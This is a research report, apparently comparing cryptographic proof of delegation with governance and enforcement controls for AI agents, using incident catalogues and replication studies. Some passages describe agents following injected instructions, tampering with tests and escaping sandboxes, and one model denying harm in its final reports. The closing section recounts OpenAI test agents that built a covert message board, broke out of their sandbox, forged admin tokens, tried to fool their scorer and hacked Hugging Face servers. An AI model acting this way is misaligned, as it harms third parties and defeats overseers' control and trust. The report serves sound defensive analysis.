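| A valid signed grant | 1 in 1,000, if someone has stolen a key | 99,000 to 1 |

With these probabilities, which are again invented, the phone call removes about 95% of the risk, even though it involves no signature and a clever impostor may get past it. A carrier that receives a few bookings a day from companies it knows may need only a list of approved customers and a phone call about anything unusual. The note about monitoring is worthless because anyone can write such a note.

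Phone calls become impractical when agents send thousands of requests an hour, while software can check a signature in a fraction of a millisecond. An allow-list is fast enough, but only if the carrier can tell that a request comes from a company on the list. So the case for signatures is mostly that they are quick and take little computation at high volume. That is a good reason to use them, but it is a weaker claim than saying that only signatures can work.

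Even o1Labs, a company whose business is zero-knowledge proofs, agrees that verification has limited uses. It recommends zero-knowledge receipts only when someone who doesn't trust the operator needs convincing, the inputs are sensitive, and agents are delegating work. It considers logs good enough if only the operator needs convincing, and an ordinary signature good enough if nothing is secret.

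### Governance layers that issue their own proofs

Some governance layers already provide the proof that, according to the argument, monitoring lacks. On a page about AI observability and monitoring, Deloitte describes software that issues a short-lived signed token for each approved action. The token specifies the action, its details, the agent, the time limit and the policy version. Every action then passes through a gateway that blocks anything the token doesn't cover.

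He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, develop a similar design in more detail. An agent in their system has no standing permission to make important changes. It can only propose one, such as shutting down a server, and the system then assembles a "justification proof". Despite the name, this is a structured record and not a mathematical proof:

JP = (M, S, Π, R, B)

- M is the proposed change.
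- S is the relevant situation, such as whether the server still receives traffic.
- Π is the set of policies that apply, with their versions.
- R is the assessment of risk.
- B is the widest permission that an approval could give.

Seven evaluators of five kinds can assess the record. They check policies, identify what else depends on the server, estimate the risk, simulate the change or pass the case to a person. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator, and for protected resources some evaluators have a veto. Each evaluator signs its decision. If the change is approved, a broker issues a temporary credential whose scope can't exceed B. For destructive actions the credential typically lasts five minutes. The system keeps the proposal, the decisions, the credential and the outcome in one record.

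He and Yu tested this in a simulated cloud with 10,000 proposed changes, of which 2,400 were unsafe. The system blocked or escalated all 2,400, and the average decision took 58 milliseconds. A simpler policy check in front of standing permissions let through 336 of the unsafe changes, or 14%.

He and Yu chose both the rules and the unsafe changes, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software follows its rules, as they acknowledge. They attribute the 336 failures (14%) to outdated or missing information, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. Of the 2,400 unsafe changes, 300 were attempts to use an approval for a different action, resource or time, and they report that the simpler check refused none of those.

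They also removed parts of the system one at a time, and these results bear more directly on whether one control can replace another.

| Part removed | What still worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| The temporary credential | The record of each decision | All 300 attempts to exceed an approval could succeed |
| The combined record | Blocking | Auditors could reconstruct 52.1% of decisions, down from 99.9% |
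| Agreement between evaluators | The structured proposal | 61 of 200 malformed evaluations would have led to approval |

Keeping a full record of decisions stopped none of the 300 attempts, while blocking still worked without the combined record. These results follow closely from the design, but they clearly illustrate why a record and a restriction can't replace each other.

The governance layer in He and Yu's system produces proof, which makes it hard to argue that governance inherently can't. But it does so for only one organisation. The signatures are convincing only to someone who trusts that organisation's evaluators, and He and Yu leave cases that span several organisations to future work. They also assume that no change can bypass the system. Both work for OpenKedge.io, and their prototype builds on their earlier system, OpenKedge.

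### One organisation, business partners and strangers

How much a governance layer can replace depends on how the companies in the purchasing example are related. The table lists what the carrier's agent needs to know and where it can find out.

| Question | All agents in one organisation | Companies under contract | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is asking? | The organisation's login system | A credential that the partners agreed on | A signature, and someone both sides trust to say whose key it is |
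| Does a grant cover the booking? | The organisation's record of delegations | The partner's server or a signed grant, unless the contract makes the question unnecessary | A signed grant |
| Has anyone withdrawn the grant? | The same record of delegations | The partner's server | The grantor's server, or a short expiry time |
| Who pays for a mistake? | The organisation | Whoever the contract makes liable | Whoever paid or left a deposit in advance |

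Suppose all the agents belong to one organisation because the manager's company has its own freight and shipping departments. A governance layer with a central record of delegations, like Ibrahim and Li's, can then replace signed grants.

Monitoring can't replace reliable identification of the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that systems often log an agent's call as if the user had made it. Verification makes monitoring more useful, because if the agent presents a credential that identifies both itself and the user, the enforcement point can record who authorised the action and which agent carried it out.

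This setting matters because it is probably the most common one. The Cipher Brief's article says, without giving figures, that most companies' agents still work inside controlled environments, though its argument is about agents that leave them. Agents that stay inside probably don't need signed proof of every delegation.

Suppose the freight company has an account with the carrier, a limit of €10,000 a month, and a contract that makes it pay for every booking from that account. The carrier needs to know only that a request came from the account and is within the limit. It can leave the freight company to check who approved the booking.

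In the original example, however, the carrier charges the manager's company, which may not have agreed to those terms. The companies can avoid this problem if the freight company pays the carrier with its own money and bills the manager's company afterwards, as subcontractors often do. Then, if the freight agent makes a €1,200 booking that nobody wanted, the freight company bears the cost unless it can persuade the manager's company to pay.

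Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for long chains. At points they call liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person who started the job for new authority. If a company accepts liability and can afford to pay, proof of the original approval is much less necessary.

This solution works for money but not for access to someone else's data. Suppose the carrier's agent asks the manager's company for a list of delivery addresses and says the freight agent has approved this. Payment from the freight company wouldn't help, because the manager's company has to know whether the freight agent was allowed to pass on access to the list, and whether it did. The manager's company can check the first in its own records, but for the second it needs a signed grant or an answer from the freight company's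 server.

*Strangers.* Advance payment works for simple purchases even when the buyer has no account or contract with the seller. A seller that has already been paid usually has little reason to ask who approved the payment. a16z crypto describes a marketplace where agents buy services from other software for as little as $0.003 and pay in the same exchange as the request.

This trade is still small. After removing artificial transactions, a16z crypto estimates that agents pay about $1.6 million a month through x402, one of the main protocols for such payments. An earlier report gave a figure of $24 million. Advance payment also protects only the seller, so the manager may still find that an agent has spent money without permission.

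The argument for proof is strongest when a stranger asks for credit, private files or a change to a system, because the receiving company can't rely on the stranger's governance layer. But a valid signature is not enough, since anyone can create a key pair and sign a grant on behalf of a company that doesn't exist. Someone has to confirm that the key belongs to a real company, preferably one that would lose something by cheating. In the freight example the contract served this purpose, but strangers have no contract. The Cipher Brief's article calls for a common, neutral system to do this, modeled on the Domain Name System, which connects internet names to addresses.

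### A hypothesis about agents with no shared history

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new British research centre, works on this third setting. The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it with a £2.4 million grant from *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million for secure coordination between AI agents. CCTI announced the grant on 9 November 2026.

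CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a new supplier. A supplier's agent claims that its company meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The records that could confirm this are confidential, and the two companies have never worked together. Human auditors can check such claims today, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

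CCTI hypothesises that agents can use cryptographic proofs to verify each other's claims, and will then reach agreements that humans, or AI without cryptography, would not. The centre is developing ways to tie data to its source and to combine that data into proofs that don't disclose it. For example, a supplier might prove from signed meter readings that its emissions per component are below a limit without revealing how many components it makes.

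CCTI is meant to avoid trusted intermediaries, but a buyer would still have to trust whatever produced the readings. Secure hardware could produce them, but the Agentic AI Foundation points out that this moves trust from the company running the software to the chip maker. Its security also depends on the attacker not having physical access to the machine. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted the keys that two widely used kinds of secure hardware rely on for their proofs, even on fully updated systems. This limitation matters for CCTI's example because a dishonest supplier would have physical access to its own machines.

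An agent also has to respond sensibly to the evidence. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten language models a negotiation in which an inventor's agent can disclose an idea to an investor's agent. A secure environment deletes the idea if there is no deal, so full disclosure is the rational choice there. The models had to judge whether the environment was secure from evidence in their input. Bottazzi and Park found that a failed security check affected all the models in the same way, but a successful one did not. If this is also true of suppliers' proofs, a valid proof may not be enough to get an agreement.

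ARIA plans a physical test site, the Scaling Trust Arena, where AI agents will run organisations that trade, make payments and operate machines. A good test of CCTI's hypothesis would repeat the same negotiations with and without proofs, then count the agreements and how many of them rested on false claims. A positive result would show that proofs help strangers make deals, but not how many unauthorised actions the lack of proofs causes today.

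### Why the argument can't rank the two gaps

Even if all four premises are true of every request between strangers, they are only about what the receiving agent can know. They don't cover how often agents receive such requests, how many of the requests are unauthorised, or what agents do wrong with permissions they already have.

Here are two imaginary years with 1,000 unauthorised actions each. The four premises are equally true in both.

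| Kind of unauthorised action | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Request from another company's agent without a valid grant | 700 | 30 |
| Action without permission inside one organisation | 100 | 270 |
| Misuse of a valid permission | 200 | 700 |

Signed grants between companies could have prevented at most 700 of these actions in Year A and 30 in Year B. Which year is closer to the real world is an empirical question. The small volume of x402 payments and The Cipher Brief's remark about controlled environments suggest that requests between strangers are still uncommon, which makes Year A less likely. But neither measures the number of unauthorised actions, and a few bad requests could do more damage than hundreds of minor mistakes.

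Counting causes is also harder than the table suggests, because an action may lack more than one control that would have stopped it. The €1,200 booking would have failed if the carrier had asked for a signed grant, or if the manager's company had told its bank to hold every new charge above €1,000 for approval. Missing verification and missing governance could therefore each be responsible for most unauthorised actions, and their shares could add up to more than 100%.

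## What incident catalogues and replications show about causes

Nobody has counted every unauthorised action by an agent, so we have to use public incidents to judge whether most involve misused permissions or ungranted requests from other companies' agents. Researchers have collected several hundred of these incidents, and one group has rebuilt about a hundred to test whether the reported cause really produces the harm. Misused permissions appear to be the more common problem, since most of the documented damage came from agents using access they already had, and false claims of authority by another company's agent are not among the common causes. But the collections include only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

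### The Agent Incident Registry

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, security researchers' reports, the press and court records, and found 602 candidates, 115 of which they merged as duplicates. Every record needs a source that someone retrieved and a quotation that supports it, so they excluded 52 leads without such a source.

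One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person then reviewed every record. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so the review probably caught mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

The registry separates realised harm, where a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible.

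| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, or attempted attack, in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that its finder disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Realised harm occurred in 38% of the records, but this percentage depends mostly on how much security researchers publish. In 336 of the records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and 24% of those involved realised harm. A single independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding that site's records raises the share from 24% to 31%.

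Kumar and colleagues also label the records with codes from a list of ten agent risks by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. Two of the codes are relevant to proof between agents:

- *Identity and privilege abuse* (ASI03) covers abuse of delegation, credentials, authorisation or inherited permissions.
- *Insecure inter-agent communication* (ASI07) covers messages that someone forges, replays, intercepts or alters on their way from one agent to another.

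The 451 records within the list's scope have 964 codes between them, and 350 have more than one. If hidden text makes an agent misuse a password, for example, the record could count under both goal hijacking and privilege abuse. Automatic rules alone assigned the codes for 175 records. Kumar and colleagues rule out using the counts to estimate how common a failure is or to rank risks, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

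Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the project's website, more optimistically suggests that users could run a query to check whether goal hijacking accounts for most incidents in real use. But a query could settle that only for the incidents in the registry, and the website itself warns that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

Even a perfect count of ASI03 wouldn't show how often missing proof was to blame, because the code could apply to cases that need different fixes. A credential tied to a key would stop a thief with a stolen token, and narrower permissions would limit an agent with administrator rights it never needed. Only the third case, a freight agent that lied about what the manager had approved, calls for a signed grant. ASI07 is closer to the disputed claim, but it also covers interceptors reading messages, which takes encryption rather than signatures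 to prevent.

The registry also has little information about controls. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish how any safeguard performed, and the agent's level of tool access is unknown in all 487. This makes the registry poor evidence about which control was missing, though it is still good evidence that certain kinds of failure happen.

### Causes of 199 incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines causes in more depth. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI models to find reports, compare them with the most detailed source available, label them and rebuild the incidents. A person settles cases that the models can't. Of the 253 reports collected, 76 needed a correction and two conflicted with their sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated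 and blamed human error.

After the checks, 199 incidents remained in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. In 72 of them the harm happened in real use. Another 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, 28 came from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

| Root cause | What happened | All 199 | The 72 with real-world harm |
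|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent followed text from a web page, an email or another outside source | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact action that a human process would have limited or sent for confirmation | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | It left the scope of its task, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, file, recipient, account or amount | 25 | 23 |
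| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | See below | 30 | 9 |

The other causes are malicious or altered components (21 of the 199), invented facts (6), failed attempts to recover from an error (2) and persuasion in conversation (1).

Untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection, account for 41% of the 199 incidents, but most of those are demonstrations. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent misinterpreted a routine task. Counting only the harmful incidents would therefore shift a security budget from blocking hidden instructions to keeping agents away from live databases.

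The labels are less certain than the table suggests. When another AI model labelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases but on the root cause in only 55. Errors on that scale would not change the finding that most incidents had no attacker, but the difference between 23 cases of a wrong target and 21 of unchecked authority is too small to be reliable.

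The count of 21 probably understates how often a missing limit contributed, because Wang and colleagues chose the cause closest to the agent's decision and used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fitted. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong database with a password it should never have had, the incident counts as a wrong target.

Incidents without an attacker grew from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker grew from 50 to 59. More companies may have given agents access to important systems, or journalists may have become more interested in such incidents. We can't tell these explanations apart without figures on how much agents are used.

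### How the replications test a cause

A report that blames a shared database for a deletion may be wrong, because the model might have deleted the data anyway. ROGUE-AI tests this by rebuilding the incident twice, once with the suspected hazard and once without it, as a *matched control*.

Wang and colleagues' main example is a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live production database. In their reconstruction, a user asks an agent to fix a search function. The project's tests use the production database and recreate one of its tables, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. The matched control has the same task and tests, but the tests use a temporary database.

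For a given model, the effect of the hazard is:

effect = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without the hazard)

Before testing any model, software checks that a deliberately reckless script causes harm in the incident version and none in the control. It also compares the two versions' files, tools and prompts. After each run, software inspects the final state of the files and accounts to determine whether harm occurred. Asking the agent would be unreliable, because in 77 of its 136 harmful runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

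Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents, each with a version that contained the hazard and a control version without it. They ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. This is strong evidence that the hazards caused most of the harm in the rebuilt environments, although in seven replications the control also differed in some other way.

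The replication is weaker evidence about what happened in each original incident, because reports often leave out the earlier conversation and the system prompt, and the builders had to fill the gaps. When another AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two sets produced harm at similar rates, in 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33. But they agreed about whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents. The totals are therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident.

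Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications. In the main runs, the five models reproduced it in 57 of the 108 (53%). Older or weaker models reproduced it in 23 more, and it appeared in another 16 after changes such as extra turns or a missing product detail. It never appeared in the remaining 12. Many of the reported mistakes are therefore ones that the five models no longer make. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models on the same replications.

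The type of hazard made a large difference:

| Type of replication | Harm with the hazard, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 0% to 28% |
| No attacker | 20% to 31% |
| Unchecked authority | 29% to 44% |
| Malicious or altered component | 49% to 73% |

Every model did worse with no attacker present than when given an untrusted instruction, though for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the gap was only one percentage point. In replications of twelve prompt injection exploits on commercial products, the models caused harm in just 2 of 180 runs. Attackers can still cause harm, though. The most harmful category was the one in which an attacker supplied the tool itself. In these cases, the user asked the agent to install something, and the agent followed the setup steps as the attacker intended.

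In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation found a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and hundreds went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues ran the only replication with a large group of agents, and they tested just the first step of this incident. They gave tasks to 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, half of which couldn't finish because the decryption key they needed had gone to another agent. A configuration file mentioned a message board, and 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for their key. When the file named a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted. In a larger run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

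Better proofs of identity would have made little difference there, since the agents weren't pretending to have someone's authority. A written instruction also failed, and Wang and colleagues conclude that shared services should be kept out of the sandbox.

### Which defences removed the harm

About half of the replications also ran with defences taken from the incident reports or the companies' fixes. In some of them, Wang and colleagues then changed the attack or hazard to get around the defence. Adding up the five models' results gives these totals:

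| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Checks on tool use, such as lists of permitted actions, narrower credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |

Confirmation and data tracking removed all the harm in the original tests. Checks on tool use also did well until the harmful action changed slightly. One check searched outgoing messages for account balances, but in the modified version the same balances were requested as an attachment, which nobody had thought to check. Schneider's rule against sending messages has the same weakness.

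The perfect score for confirmation overstates how well it works. The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired, whereas Ganesan warns that people may stop reading approval requests carefully. With confirmation switched on, GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation than without it, but the tasks differed between the two conditions, so the effect of confirmation on task completion is unclear.

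One successful defence was cryptographic. In a replication in which a tool changed after the user had approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the tool's description and software checked the hash at each call. Zhou's certificates rely on the same idea. But the hash shows only that a tool is unchanged, not whether another agent has permission to make a request.

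Wang and colleagues also tested warning the agent. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 replications that it had repeatedly failed, so harm started high, at 85% to 98% of runs. Adding a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", reduced harm to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. An irrelevant note of the same length left harm at 83% to 98%. The warning is easy to add, but someone has to know about the hazard to write it, and much of the harm remained for most models.

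Wang and colleagues' results show that enforcement can stop many documented failures. Their list of defences doesn't include signed grants between agents, so the results don't compare enforcement with proof of authority.

### Four ways that credentials fail

Ganesan reaches a different emphasis by starting from credentials. In the five incidents he examines, he identifies four classes of failure:

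- *Ambient bearer secrets.* The agent, and any other program on the same machine, can read passwords and tokens that work from anywhere.
- *In-agent controls.* Safeguards run inside the program they are supposed to restrain, so text that misleads the agent can also disable them.
- *Over-broad scope.* A credential allows far more than the task needs and lasts far longer.
- *Missing attribution.* A service can't distinguish the agent's actions from its user's, and nothing connects an action to the person who authorised it.

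In one of the incidents, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Keys that never leave secure hardware would have left much less worth stealing, which supports the use of cryptographic credentials. The other classes of incident need more than that. Where the controls sit inside the agent, they need an enforcement point outside it. Where the scope is too broad, someone needs to write a narrower permission, because signing an overly broad grant would leave it just as dangerous as an overly broad token.

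Ganesan chose incidents that involved coding agents or developer credentials and illustrated different mechanisms, so the four classes can't show how common credential failures are among all incidents. He expects his own design to block three of the five incidents and limit the damage in the other two, but he judged this from the incident reports rather than measuring it.

### Which control each cause calls for

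Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues sort incidents by whether cryptographic proof between agents would have stopped them. The sorting below is therefore this report's interpretation of Wang and colleagues' definitions, not their finding. The first test is whether the receiver could have refused the request because the requester had no valid signed grant. If not, the second test is whether an enforcement point could have refused it under a rule someone might reasonably have written beforehand.

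| Root cause | Incidents out of 199 | Most useful control | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 82 | Enforcement point that knows where the instruction came from | A signed grant could help if the instruction came through another agent |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | Enforcement point | Few, because the definition already describes a missing limit |
| Goal overreach | 27 | Enforcement point | The sandbox may itself have been the enforcement point that failed |
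| Wrong target | 25 | Enforcement point | A modest payment to the wrong account could pass any reasonable rule |
| Malicious or altered component | 21 | Enforcement point that checks hashes or signatures | A tool that was malicious from the start can have a valid signature |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | Enforcement point | Only if someone turned the instruction into a rule for software |
| Invented facts | 6 | Neither | Signed source data might expose some of them |
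| Failed recovery | 2 | Enforcement point | Depends on whether the final step was unusual enough to block |
| Persuasion | 1 | Neither | A spending cap could limit the loss |

The case for an enforcement point is clearest for unchecked authority and instruction disregard, which together make up 35 of the 199 incidents and 28 of the 72 with real-world harm. The case is also fairly good for wrong targets. Keeping the production password out of the agent's reach would often have been enough, and this requires no knowledge of what the agent intended.

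Proof between agents is not the main remedy for any root cause in the table. The incidents where it is most likely to have helped are among the eight that Wang and colleagues place in a multi-agent setting. Three of those eight were caused by untrusted instructions and one by unchecked authority. A signed grant might have stopped some of these four, which make up 2% of the catalogue. It would probably have done nothing about the other four, in which agents exceeded their goals or ignored an instruction.

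That 2% is only a rough guide, because an attack that Wang and colleagues file under another category, such as enterprise software, may also have passed through a second agent. Individual cases are also hard to judge. In one incident, an agent relayed a message in Morse code that led a wallet's agent to transfer money out. The wallet's agent would have refused if it had required the owner's signature. But if the owner had already authorized the relaying agent to order transfers, the signature check would have passed.

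Defining cryptographic verification more broadly raises the share. Generously counting all 21 incidents with malicious or altered components brings the total to 25, about one in eight. Hardware-bound keys would also have reduced the damage in incidents where an attacker stole a token, but the labels don't show how many there were.

Sorting the 72 harmful incidents by permission gives a less definite result. The 17 incidents of goal overreach and instruction disregard look mostly like actions without permission inside one organisation. The 23 incidents of unchecked authority and prompt injection look mostly like misuse of permission. The 23 incidents in which an agent acted on the wrong target could be either. If a user asks an agent to clean up a test database and it deletes the live one, the agent's password allowed the deletion, but the user's request did not. Misuse therefore accounts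 for roughly a third to two-thirds of the 72, depending largely on whether the password or the request counts as permission.

Under either reading, the agent usually worked for the organisation or person that suffered the harm. The harm therefore rarely began with a false claim from someone else's agent, as in Year B, and this similarity matters most for the disputed claim.

Rare incidents may still be easy to cause. The statistical test confirmed the reported cause in 7 of the 9 multi-agent replications, compared with 32 of the 108 replications overall. Nine is a small sample, but the result suggests that how agents handle requests from one another could become a larger problem if such requests became more common.

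### Incidents that never reach a catalogue

The small number of incidents between agents partly reflects how little agents from different companies have dealt with each other so far. The catalogue's eight multi-agent incidents are 4% of its total, but nobody has published what share of all agent activity is multi-agent work. If that share were 1%, the incident rate for multi-agent work would be about four times as high as elsewhere. If it were 10%, the rate would be well below average.

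Some failures are also much easier to notice than others. When an agent deletes a live database, customers complain within minutes. The €1,200 freight booking might lead only to a disputed charge and a refund a month later, which no journalist would hear about and neither company would have much reason to publish. Incident catalogues therefore probably underrepresent requests without a valid grant, though nobody knows by how much.

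An incident that affects several companies can also be hard to recognise as a single incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token can't link an agent's activity with one company to its activity with another, or connect an agent to the sub-agents it created. If one agent overcharged five companies, the overcharges could look like five unrelated billing errors. Stronger identities for agents would make such incidents easier to count, so the lack of verification may hide some of the evidence that it is needed.

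Each catalogue also depends on what its compilers looked for. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Deliberate overreach is common in that list because only such cases were included. Kumar and colleagues searched in English. They also note that public reports seldom mention safeguards that worked, so it is impossible to calculate from their registry how often any safeguard succeeds.

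The compilers' interests are another reason for caution. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest in choosing and labelling records, because their employer sells products for securing agents. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they finalized the data. Ganesan proposes a remedy for the failures he identifies. Wang and colleagues work at a university and have released their code and replications, so others can at least check their results.

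### Why surveys of companies do not settle the matter

Surveys could in principle reach incidents that companies never publish, but the existing ones measure different things:

| Survey | Companies affected | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 65% | A security incident related to AI agents in the past 12 months |
| A survey that Intelligibberish describes | 88% | A confirmed or suspected security incident with an AI agent |
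| Lumos, as InfoQ reports | 96% | Any identity-related incident in the past year |

Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* draws on responses from 418 IT and security professionals. The figure in Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) includes suspected incidents, and the one in InfoQ (2026) is not limited to agents, so a stolen employee password could count. The percentages also count companies rather than actions, so a company with one harmless incident adds as much to them as a company with a thousand serious ones.

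Greenberg's *Over-priviledged AI Systems Driving Security Incidents* reports on interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders by Teleport, which sells access-control software. Teleport found 4.5 times as many incidents at companies whose AI systems had excessive permissions. Its chief executive concludes that the danger comes from the access rather than the AI. He may be right about access, and Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with that. But companies that grant broad permissions may also run more agents or be more careless in general, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

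Excessive permissions are also a different problem from missing proof. A survey could tell Year A from Year B only if it recorded, for each incident, whose agent made the request and whether a valid grant covered it.

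## Recent incidents examined for the control that was missing

A few incidents from 2026 come with the details that surveys leave out, because the companies involved published reports or had to answer questions in parliament. We can ask the same three questions about each one:

1. Did the agent hold a valid credential, or a permission from someone entitled to give it?
2. Would the system that received the request have refused it, if that system had checked for delegated authority?
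3. Did anyone see the action soon enough to stop it?

The published accounts mostly settle the first and third questions. The second is about what would have happened if the missing control had been in place, so any answer to it is a judgement.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and bring back a secret code, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's network. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

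In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the package service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents didn't have to break in, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for installing packages, which also let them leave and read notes.

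By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over the service. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic crashed the service. The company took the service offline, withdrew the shared credential and resumed the tests two days later. On 8 July agents started a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names.

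According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

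The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around.

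On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

The answer to the first question depends on the stage of the incident. The message board was a misuse of permission, because the agents used a credential that OpenAI had given them for another purpose. In the attack, the agents acted without permission. The users' credentials worked, but the users had exposed them by accident and had not given the agents any permission.

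If each Hugging Face credential had been tied to a private key, as in the freight example, a copy found in a dataset would have been useless. That would probably have closed the route the agents took, but it might not have prevented the attack. Anyone can sign up for a Hugging Face account and upload data, and some of the flaws were in how its servers processed uploaded data. An agent with its own new account might have got just as far.

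OpenAI's package service illustrates both a missing signature check and the limits of a working one. In June the agents presented a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and a fault caused the service to give them a genuine one. A correct signature check would have rejected the forged token. In July agents copied the key that the service used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July agents running on another model found that key among leftover files and used it to sign a new token. The signature was valid, so the service let them in.

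METR also found a kind of delegation between the agents: one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and many of those agents passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents whose records METR sampled at random, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from this one. Nobody had given it authority over the rest. A rule that agents accept work only with a signed grant from OpenAI would have forbidden all of this, but the agents were cooperating willingly and had no reason to apply such a rule to each other. *AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." Software outside the models would have had to enforce the rule, and it would have had to treat folder names as messages.

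The third question has the most uncomfortable answer, because people did see the warning signs:

- *Late May.* An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
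- *5 July.* A second alarm led staff to the administrator-level break-in. Testing resumed on 7 July.
- *19 July.* A third alarm started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face the next day. By then the attack had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had already announced it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure to notice and act on warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the incident leaders did not understand the message board's importance at the time.

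The staff who investigated on 27 June confirmed that the alarm was real, and they had two weeks before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. But they had no rule that a test must stop when its agents use a shared service to get around their isolation, and stay stopped until someone has explained why. This was a failure of governance more than of detection, and a cryptographic signature would not have corrected it.

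OpenAI also had a stronger control that it wasn't using in these tests. Its "auto-review" system has a second model examine risky tool calls before they run, and either blocks them or asks the user. When OpenAI later ran it on records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result is preliminary, and it comes from a company testing its own product on finished records, not live actions. Still, the attack involved a long series of harmful steps, and a control that caught most of them before they ran would probably have interrupted it.

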